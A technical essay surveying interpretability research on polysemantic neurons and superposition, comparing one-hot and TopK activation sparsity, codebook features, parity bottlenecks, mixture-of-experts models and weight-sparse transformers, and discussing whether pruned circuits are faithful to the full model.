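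Squared error doesn't remove the incentive to mix features when dimensions are scarce. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a squared-error model in which the most important features each get their own dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Sharing disappears only if the features' kurtosis is 3 or less. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is high for features that are usually absent. Most features of language are usually absent, so sharing dimensions can lower the loss for them.

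A more recent result weakens the exception further. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used squared error to train sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 50 orthogonal features. Each input contained about 11 features on average, but the autoencoder could use only five units per input. It learned units that mixed correlated features and had an error of 2.73. Under the same limit, a correct autoencoder with one unit per feature had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct solution isn't a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it. When they allowed only one active unit per input, the units were highly polysemantic.

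This result matters for Bricken and colleagues' choice of method. They expected squared error to prevent the problem they had found in one-hot models from recurring in their autoencoders, but it can do so only if the autoencoder can use enough units at once. The result also suggests a second explanation for why neurons in the one-hot models stay polysemantic, since a passage of text usually has several features and a one-hot layer can activate only one neuron to represent them.

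### How many neurons would be enough

Bricken and colleagues conclude that no change of architecture will produce a fully monosemantic language model. They compare a model that represents many features polysemantically with one that represents fewer features monosemantically. A model faces that choice only if it has too few neurons to represent every feature monosemantically. In the four-feature example, three neurons are enough, because A, B and C can each have one and D can be represented by none of them firing. The loss is then zero, and having any neuron represent more than one feature would raise it.

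The same calculation for 1,000 equally common features shows how the incentive depends on the number of neurons. At most one neuron fires at a time. In the monosemantic arrangement, each neuron represents one feature, and the model can't tell the remaining features apart. In the shared arrangement, the neurons and the silent state split the features as evenly as possible.

| Neurons | Cross-entropy, monosemantic | Cross-entropy, shared | Squared error, either arrangement |
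|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.12 | 2.29 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 3.11 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under cross-entropy, sharing neurons between features is much better when neurons are scarce and remains better when 900 are available. The advantage disappears only when there is a neuron for practically every feature. The argument for polysemantic neurons therefore applies only to narrow layers and doesn't rule out a monosemantic model with a sufficiently wide layer.

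A one-hot layer is hard to make "sufficiently wide" for real text, because features occur together. If 20 features can each be present or absent independently, a one-hot layer needs about a million neurons to distinguish all the combinations. Each neuron might have a clear meaning, such as "the word *the* in a physics text", but no single neuron would represent physics. A layer in which several neurons can fire at once needs only 20 neurons. The failure of one-hot activation is therefore weak evidence against milder forms of activation sparsity.

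Bricken and colleagues could reply that no layer is ever wide enough. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and features kept splitting into more specific ones as they enlarged the dictionary. They suggest that there may be no correct number of features to find. If so, no model can be fully monosemantic at any width, but neither can a sparse autoencoder, so the objection would not favour either approach.

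Their experiments can't settle the matter, because the section on architectural approaches describes them in a few sentences, with no layer widths, losses or examples of polysemantic neurons. The statement of author contributions credits Brian Chen with models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation", a looser description than one-hot, and says that he devised the four-feature example after the experiments. The example is therefore an explanation of something already observed, and nobody tested it by, say, widening the layer to see whether the polysemantic neurons disappeared.

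Bricken and colleagues also don't say there how they judged the neurons. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria, such as whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs or plays a single causal role, and that a unit can pass one but fail another. Some of the mixing may also have been incidental, as it may have been in work by Lecomte and others, where *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes the polysemantic neurons to sparse regularization or noise.

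### Evidence from wider layers

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) reports the closest published experiment to a wide one-hot layer. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head and MLP layer with the most similar vector from a list of 10,000 learned "codes", so that only one code per list was active at a time. They trained the model to predict sequences of digits generated by a machine with 100 states. The relevant features were the 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and a digit. Together, these far outnumbered the 128 neurons that they count in each MLP layer, but there were far fewer of them than codes in each list.

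Many codes had a clear meaning. Codes that stood for a state identified it with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best matching neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes in the MLP layers with those for another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. The training loss included cross-entropy and a squared-error term that kept each code close to the activation it replaced. Cross-entropy evidently doesn't prevent units that activate one at a time from being interpretable when there are plenty of them, at least on an artificial task.

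However, the restriction reduced the share of valid transitions in the model's generated sequences from 96.8 to 63.7 per cent. For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues used at least eight codes at a time. With eight codes per attention head, the loss of a 24-layer model rose from 2.41 to 2.74.

Width also helps in layers that allow more neurons to fire. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained language models on chess games and measured how well individual neurons matched properties of the board. Wider MLP layers scored higher. Sparser activations usually helped too, but the sparsest were not always best, which fits the suspicion that one-hot activation is too sparse. The wide model in *Sparse Transformer*, which keeps eight active neurons per MLP layer, is further evidence that architecture can make neurons much more readable.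 *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports significantly less polysemanticity in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many small MLPs, so they have many neurons but use only some of them for each token.

None of these models is fully monosemantic, and giving every feature its own neuron would take a lot of computation in a large model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a count of up to 34 million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and notes that adding very wide layers to an otherwise narrow transformer is inefficient. Jermyn and colleagues made a simple attempt to save computation in their toy networks by activating only a few of the neurons, but the loss rose substantially.

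## Hard activation sparsity: readable neurons and superposition in the residual stream

A one-hot layer can represent only one feature at a time, and SoLU lets weak activations through. A layer can avoid both problems by keeping a fixed number of its largest activations and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse Transformer* applies this rule to small language models, whose MLP layers compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

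$V_{\text{in}}$ holds the neurons' input weights. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is one neuron's output vector, so the layer adds a weighted sum of at most $K$ of these vectors to the residual stream. The other neurons' activations are exactly zero, so normalization cannot amplify them as it can amplify small activations in SoLU. But TopK sets no minimum activation, so the smallest of the $K$ activations can still be close to zero.

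### Trading width for sparsity

The models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained them on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. They combined seven widths, from 1 to 64 times the width of the stream, with five settings of $K$ (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit), which makes 35 models. A simple law fits the final loss, with $M$ as the width multiplier:

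$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

The law accounts for 94 per cent of the variation. According to it, doubling the width lowers the loss by 2.6 per cent, and cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises it by 3.2 per cent. To cancel that increase, the layer has to become $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ times as wide. With both exponents at the ends of their confidence intervals, this factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0.

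This understates how much extra width sparsity requires, because a model with $K = 64$ is already sparse. The researchers used $M = 32$ and $K = 8$ for their main model, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. The dense model with about the same loss has no activation limit and only 1,024 neurons per layer, so keeping eight activations takes about eight times the width.

The law is also less exact than its good fit suggests. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, which reached 1.466. That error is about half the predicted effect of cutting $K$ from 64 to 8. Designers can't widen the layer indefinitely either, because some neurons in very wide, very sparse layers almost never fire. These dead neurons were 3.5 per cent of neurons in the main model but 22.9 per cent in the model with $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, even though the researchers regularly reset neurons that had stopped firing.

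### How readable the neurons are

The researchers scored 100 neurons from each model. For each one, GPT-4o-mini read the contexts in which the neuron fired most strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to sort 20 new examples, ten in which the neuron fired and ten in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
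| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from the limit on activations.

The score is still too high for neurons whose weak firings don't fit their description, because stronger firings are more likely to be among the ten active examples. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1.0 on 100 tokens that fit its description and at 0.1 on 900 tokens that don't. The strong firings are a tenth of the total but make up just over half of the sample. A judge who applied the description perfectly would score 0.76. If every firing were equally likely to be sampled, the same judge would score only 0.55. The bias is milder than in the SoLU study, where evaluators mostly saw strong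 firings.

The researchers also examined 20 neurons at several levels of activation. How well the weak activations fit a neuron's main pattern varies from neuron to neuron. One neuron fires when a character learns a moral lesson, and at about a tenth of its maximum it still responds to phrases such as "learned that" and "learned her lesson". Another fires on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at a tenth of its maximum it fires on ordinary words such as "that" and "it" in sentences where no surprise follows. Nobody has counted how many neurons respond to unrelated text in this way when they fire weakly.

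Individual predictions depend on few neurons. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers set all but 11 MLP neurons to zero, the model kept 96 per cent of that probability. When they removed only those 11, it kept 20 per cent. They searched for a similar set of neurons on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95 per cent of the probability, and the median was 12.

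How small a twelve-neuron circuit is depends on how many neurons could have taken part. At most 40 fire on any one token, or about 400 over a ten-word prompt. The search also removes only MLP neurons, so the attention layers keep running in full. A circuit that is sufficient may not be necessary. In one story about a girl brushing her hair, three neurons are enough for the model to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves the word with 90 per cent of its original probability, so other neurons must be able to produce it too.

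### The residual stream stays crowded

TopK restricts the MLP layers but not the residual stream. Each layer of the main model has 8,192 neurons that write to a stream of 256 dimensions. At most 256 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. *Sparse Transformer* does not measure this overlap.

They also set a minimum. For $N$ vectors of equal length in $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between two of them is at least

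$$\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}.$$

With $N = 8{,}192$ and $d = 256$, this is 0.0038, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.06. Random directions overlap about as much, so a random arrangement is close to the best possible on average.

An overlap of 0.06 does little harm when few neurons are active, so a limit on active neurons makes superposition in the stream much easier to tolerate. Suppose a later layer reads one neuron's contribution by measuring how far the stream extends in that neuron's direction. Each other active neuron adds an error of about 0.06 times its own activation. If the activations are equally strong and the errors have random signs, seven other neurons produce a total error of about $\sqrt{7} \times 0.0625 \approx 0.17$ of the signal. If all 8,192 neurons were active, the error would be more than five times the signal. Training can also reduce the error by giving neurons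 that often fire together directions that overlap less.

This calculation covers only one layer. After five layers, the stream contains the outputs of up to 40 neurons, which raises the typical error to about 0.39. It also contains the token's initial vector and everything the attention layers have written, neither of which TopK restricts.

The stream is in superposition only to the extent that later layers must distinguish between neurons whose output vectors overlap. Several neurons may detect different situations that all call for the word "eat", and they could share an output direction without disrupting any later layer. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the stream represents 8,192 separate features.

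*Sparse Transformer* found that a layer's neurons are hard to recover from their summed output, at least with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained one on the output of the third MLP layer, with 8,192 units, eight of them active. This matched the layer exactly, so a perfect solution existed. The autoencoder reconstructed the output with an error of under 4 per cent, but the average cosine between a neuron's output vector and the closest one the autoencoder learned was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Overlap between the neurons' output vectors may not fully explain the autoencoder's poor recovery, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that autoencoders can learn mixed units even when the true features are orthogonal.

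The sparse layer probably didn't create this superposition. The dense layer with the same loss also has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and if each of its neurons responds to many features, it may represent as many features as the sparse layer. TopK separates the features inside the MLP layer, and they overlap again when they return to the stream.

Judged by the three tests, the model satisfies its constraint exactly, and the overlap is unavoidable because each layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. The evidence that later layers depend on the overlap is indirect, and nobody has run a blocking test. The most direct way to prevent the overlap would be to give each neuron in a layer its own dimension of the stream. The stream would then be 32 times as wide, and an attention matrix that maps the stream to itself would have about 1,000 times as many weights. Even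 then, the stream would have enough dimensions for only one of the five layers.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The researchers also used the same model to observe readable neurons becoming polysemantic. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the third MLP layer, which has 8,192 sparse neurons. Given the same input, the dense layer reproduced the original layer's output with an error of about 8 per cent.

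To match the two sets of neurons, the researchers measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each dense neuron's activity. These numbers are consistent, because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one and $20 \times 8 = 160$. One dense neuron combined four main functions: predicting parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", the word "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

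A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons matched to it. The average cosine similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matches. The resemblance is clearly stronger than chance, but much of each dense neuron's weight vector is still unexplained.

Sparse neurons that often fired together shared more dense neurons than those that seldom did. Interference alone would favor the opposite, because features that share a neuron interfere only when they occur together. This may be because the dense layer was trained on squared error. Two features that usually appear together require similar outputs, so merging them adds little error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoders, also trained on squared error, mixed correlated features too.

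The experiment supports the idea that polysemantic neurons result from compression, using features that a model learned from text. It doesn't show that an ordinary dense model is a compressed version of some sparse one, because this dense layer was trained only to copy a sparse layer, never to predict text. The figure of 150 also depends on the eightfold compression the researchers chose.

### Restricting what the layers write and read

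If a wider residual stream is impractical, a designer can instead restrict what layers write to the stream or read from it. Tamkin and colleagues' codebook features restrict what a layer writes to a sum of codes from its list, with every chosen code weighted equally. The size of an activation therefore carries no information, so the network can't use weak activations to pass information between layers.

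Tamkin and colleagues placed the codebooks just before the addition to the residual stream and left the stream intact, because an uninterrupted stream makes deep networks easier to train. The stream sums the codes from all layers, and the codes overlap just as the sparse neurons' output vectors do. In the model with 10,000 codes per codebook, each MLP layer writes to a stream of only 128 dimensions.

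A code can also be hard to read because of where it fires. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting might fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention. A codebook limits what a layer can write at one token, but not which token the network uses to store a given piece of information.

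Codebooks that allow only a few codes hurt performance. The 24-layer language model with eight codes per attention head did slightly worse than an ordinary model with less than half as many parameters. Allowing 64 codes removed more than half of the increase in loss. On the artificial task, using 128 codes instead of one brought the share of valid transitions almost back to that of the model without codebooks, but a sum of 128 codes in a 128-dimensional stream is hardly sparse. Gao and colleagues consider it an open question how codebooks behave in larger models.

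Parity bottlenecks restrict what MLP layers can read from the residual stream. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* places one at the input of every MLP layer. The bottleneck describes the incoming vector with 48 features out of more than 33,000, rebuilds the vector from those features, and passes only the rebuilt version to the MLP layer, which therefore cannot use anything in the stream that the 48 features leave out.

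Storing so many feature directions for every layer would take a lot of memory, so the model computes them as needed. It writes a feature's number in binary. For each coordinate, it checks whether a fixed subset of the binary digits contains an even or an odd number of ones, and sets the coordinate to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ accordingly. The researchers prove that with their choice of subsets, the cosine between any two features is at most

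$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

in size, which is about 0.04 for their larger model, where $d = 2{,}048$. (The first $d$ features are simply the coordinates themselves, and the bound covers those too.)

This guarantee is much firmer than the sparse transformer's, which allows two output vectors to be nearly parallel. But it limits the overlap between each pair of features, not the total interference. If all 47 other active features had the maximum overlap with one feature, all with the same sign, the error would be about twice the signal. With random signs and typical overlaps, it would be about 0.15 times the signal.

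The design still allowed a feature's activation to be positive or negative, and the researchers found that training usually gave the two signs unrelated meanings. They therefore counted each feature as two, one for each sign. This fix needed nothing more because the sign already showed which meaning applied, but someone had to inspect the features to discover the problem.

The residual stream remains dense. The MLP layers write to it freely, and the attention layers read it without a bottleneck. The researchers also tried placing bottlenecks before attention, but the loss was similar and the features seemed harder to interpret, so they restricted only the MLP layers. Attention can therefore still use overlapping features that no bottleneck has separated out.

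The 1.3-billion-parameter parity model needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach roughly the loss that an ordinary model reached after 3 billion, and it processed each token more slowly. The researchers estimate that training costs 8 to 14 times as much overall. On three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she", they could change the parity model's answer by editing fewer features than they needed to edit with sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. However, the parity model's features scored lower than those of two kinds of autoencoder on an automated test of how well descriptions fit the features.

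### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large language models now use a form of hard sparsity for efficiency, not readability. In mixture-of-experts models, a router chooses which small MLPs, called experts, receive each token. This provides the width that sparse activations need without a matching rise in computation.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) trained very small networks to compress a list of features and rebuild it. With the same total number of parameters, networks with experts had less superposition than dense ones, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. The dense networks represented more features than they had dimensions, while those with experts represented about as many features as dimensions. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other.

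The dense networks also had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, so superposition evidently improved their performance, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased. Chaudhari and colleagues call the networks with experts "more monosemantic", by which they mean that the networks have less superposition. A neuron in such a network may still respond to several features. Their networks have no residual stream. In a transformer, all the experts write to the same stream, where features from different experts can interfere again.

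*The Expert Strikes Back* studies neurons in 12 real language models. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, from a few neurons. Classifiers that used a single neuron did much better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones. They did better on OLMoE, which uses one billion parameters per token, than on a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. They did worse on Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, than on models that activate a smaller share.

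The method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. The researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to contain a suitable neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received, so the router had already partly sorted them. A neuron that detects one of the 58 concepts well may also fire on many things outside that set. The study is good evidence that these models contain more neurons that track a familiar concept, but weaker evidence that those neurons track nothing else. The researchers say that some superposition probably remains.

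Whole experts may also mix unrelated features. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In both OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups. They should fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 17 if they were random.

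Eleven groups is closer to random than to a single subject, even allowing that a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50. Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons. Unrelated features seldom occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Training also usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each one among many experts.

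*The Expert Strikes Back* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMoE. In that study, a language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert's role, and most descriptions predicted well where the expert would be active. But the model based each description on the 20 passages in which the expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues looked for whatever led the router to choose the expert, however small its output. Both results would follow if an expert had one clear role when its output was large and many unrelated roles when it was small.

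## Weight-sparse transformers: concepts spread over redundant units

Unlike a limit on active neurons, a limit on weights restricts the residual stream, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao (not the Gao who surveyed intrinsic interpretability), Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers under such a limit. They report much smaller circuits than in ordinary models, but some of what makes networks hard to read remained.

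In an ordinary transformer, one can change what the residual stream's coordinates mean without changing the output. Sparse weights allow little more than reordering or rescaling the coordinates, because most other changes would create more nonzero weights than the limit permits. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single coordinate, or residual channel, represents.

Spreading a concept out also uses up more of the limited number of weights. Writing a concept to five channels takes five weights, and each neuron that reads it back from all five needs five more. A model with few weights should therefore keep each concept in as few places as possible.

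### How training keeps the weights sparse

After each optimizer step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They start with a dense model and lower the fraction of weights they keep over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The gradients stay dense, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. They set the number of nonzero weights separately from the model's width, so they can widen a model without adding nonzero weights. Most of their models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels.

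They also limit activations mildly, keeping only the largest quarter wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes, or writes back. This does not directly make the stream sparse, because the stream adds up what all the layers write and its channels are rarely exactly zero. But its activations had higher kurtosis in models with sparser weights, a sign that they were closer to sparse.

One part of the model is deliberately dense. A 2,048 by 2,048 table adjusts the prediction directly from the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize which tokens commonly follow which. The table is a large bypass, with 4.2 million entries, but it is readable because each entry is the amount by which one token raises or lowers another's score as the next token.

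### Smaller circuits for Python tasks

The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. One task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Another is to work out from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a residual channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The researchers learned an on-off switch for every node by minimizing the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. They froze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

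At any given target, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on the task. If the model had contained a complete spare copy of the circuit, the damage would have been milder. In the activation-sparse model trained on children's stories, by contrast, deleting the three neurons sufficient for "mirror" hardly changed the prediction.

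The factor of 16 counts edges, and a model with fewer weights can have fewer edges in its circuits without having fewer nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in image classifiers pruned after training. Compared with the dense model, the circuits for recognizing a class of image had about a third as many weights at 70 per cent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 per cent, but slightly more nodes. Zhang removed weights from trained networks of fixed width, whereas Gao and colleagues limited the weights during training and could widen their models, so the result may not apply to their models. It still shows that an edge count alone can't establish that a decision involves fewer nodes.

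### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings is the clearest success. Gao and colleagues could explain all 12 of its nodes and all 9 of its edges.

The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both tokens, so it detects that a quotation has begun. A second neuron is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one, so it records the type of quotation mark.

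A head in a later attention layer then moves this information to the end of the string. An attention head computes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q\,k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q\,k_i)},$$

where $q$ is a query at the current token and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at token $j$. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, while the query is a positive constant. The head therefore gives most of its weight to the opening quotation mark and copies its type. A positive output favours a closing double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

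The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the key and value channels to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes have the same meaning on all kinds of code. One channel, for example, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example for its clarity and that other nodes are less consistent.

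OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit as sufficient and necessary for the task, but notes that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted.

### Information in the size of an activation

A second task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. The head writes this average to a single residual channel, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A later head makes `]]` more likely if the value exceeds a threshold.

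A single channel is easy to find, but knowing that it is active isn't enough to know what it represents. Gao and colleagues describe nodes that take one value for text outside a list, another inside a flat list and a third inside a nested list. Limiting the number of nonzero weights doesn't limit how many meanings a single node can have.

Averaging makes the number unreliable. Suppose the detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.10, while a nested list with two among 40 gives 0.05, so the nested list appears shallower. Gao and colleagues predicted such failures from the circuit and confirmed them in the unpruned model, which closed long nested lists with a single bracket. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two. These tests are good evidence that the unpruned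 model uses the size of the activation. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so this way of storing depth doesn't seem to be a consequence of sparse weights.

To test how much the size of activations matters in general, the team replaced every node in their pruned circuits with a step function that allowed only two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks. The results were noisy, but circuits usually tolerated the change better when the model had more nonzero weights, given the same total number of parameters. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, however. Allowing fewer nonzero weights may therefore shrink the circuit but put more information into each activation. That would be mild evasion, because a graded value is harder to explain than an on-off one but can still have a clear meaning, as nesting depth does.

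### Duplicate nodes

Gao and colleagues had to merge nodes by hand to describe the nesting circuit simply. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write nesting depth to the same residual channel, and their contributions are highly correlated. The team deleted layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate.

They warn that merging nodes this way can hide superposition. Suppose one node responds to brackets and dates, and another responds to brackets and file names. On a task about brackets, the two look identical, so a researcher might replace them with one "bracket" node. The diagram would then omit dates and file names, which explain why the model had two nodes.

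A correlation measured only on the task can't rule this out, so the team tested the merge on ordinary code. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. A scaled copy therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of what layer 3 contributes through this channel. In a similar check on an MLP layer near the output that seemed to do little more than rescale the answer, a linear replacement recovered about 78 per cent of the loss.

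Gao and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is probably harmless. For these nodes I mostly agree, though I wouldn't call them redundant, because layer 3 seems to do something useful by amplifying the signal from layer 2. The copy makes the circuit longer but is still readable, so it doesn't hide what the circuit does. The unexplained fifth could be noise from a poor linear fit or a small amount of separate information, and the published tests don't distinguish the two.

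Duplicate units would get around the constraint if each copy also did a different job and people could recover the concept only by combining the copies. Gao and colleagues report something close to this in their more complex circuits, where concepts are often "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks". They say this happens much less than in dense models, but they don't count how many nodes it affects.

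### A little superposition, or too few channels

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for why concepts are spread over redundant units. A model may fundamentally benefit from using a little superposition across small groups of nodes. Or their models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of units.

The first explanation is plausible because sparse weights make superposition harder but don't prevent it. A stream of 2,048 channels contains about 2.1 million pairs, so a model that assigned each concept to a pair could represent far more concepts than it has channels. Writing each concept would take only one more weight than if it had its own channel. Two concepts that shared a channel would overlap considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each used its channels equally, but the model could tolerate that if they seldom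 occurred together.

This also qualifies a claim in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project. The post says the main advantage of sparse weights is certainty that a model's interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights, the connections in dense models that exist only because features overlap. That certainty assumes that each neuron or channel is a single feature. If a channel carries two concepts, a weight that reads one also reads the other.

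If concepts are smeared across nodes because the models are too narrow, widening the models should reduce the smearing. When the team widened a model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits became smaller, as this explanation predicts. But they measured circuit size rather than how many concepts share nodes, and the same improvement could occur even if some superposition remained useful at every width. A direct test would count the nodes that each of a fixed set of concepts occupies in models of increasing width.

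The amount of computation needed for training makes that test difficult. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors efficiently multiply solid blocks of numbers, but scattered nonzero weights leave most of that capacity unused. Many neurons also stop activating during training. The team found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

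They suggest using sparse models to explain dense ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. If this worked widely, the extra compute sparse models need would matter less, but explanations of the dense model would depend on the bridges as well as on the sparse model's circuit.

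### Circuits that the pruning search creates

All of these circuits come from a search that deletes nodes to lower a loss, and such a search can find a circuit that the full model never used. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) tested for this on two-layer models trained on short stories. Three of the models were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and one was dense.

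The basic result mostly held up. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so these reductions can't simply reflect fewer edges, which was the concern that Zhang's image classifiers raised. Drori also limited the residual stream to a quarter of its channels at a time, which slightly lowered the loss. At least in these small models, good performance did not depend on an unrestricted stream, though a limit of one quarter is loose.

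Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. Nothing in the stories would teach a model the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled it by choosing which nodes to delete. Choosing nodes is itself a kind of training, which sets one switch per node instead of adjusting the weights.

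Other circuits did perform a sensible task, but not in the way the full model did. One attention head in the full model attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, which still worked because the values the head averaged were large only on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labelling these nodes from the pruned model would therefore misdescribe what they do in the full model.

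Such circuits can also fail where the model succeeds. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences in which the two people had different genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. A circuit can get these sentences right either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits put almost no probability on the right pronoun, so they must have used the second rule. The full model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time on such sentences, which it could not have done with that rule alone.

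Normalization explains part of the problem. The final normalization divides the stream by its overall size, and deleting nodes makes the stream smaller, so the nodes that remain have a larger effect. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours "she", and everything else in the stream has a length of 50. After division, the component for "she" is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 50^2}} \approx 0.20.$$

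If we now keep 5 of the 100 nodes and delete enough of the rest to leave a length of 1, the component becomes $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.45$. The five nodes now push the prediction toward "she" more strongly than all 100 did. If the model still divided by the original size, the five would contribute only about 0.01.

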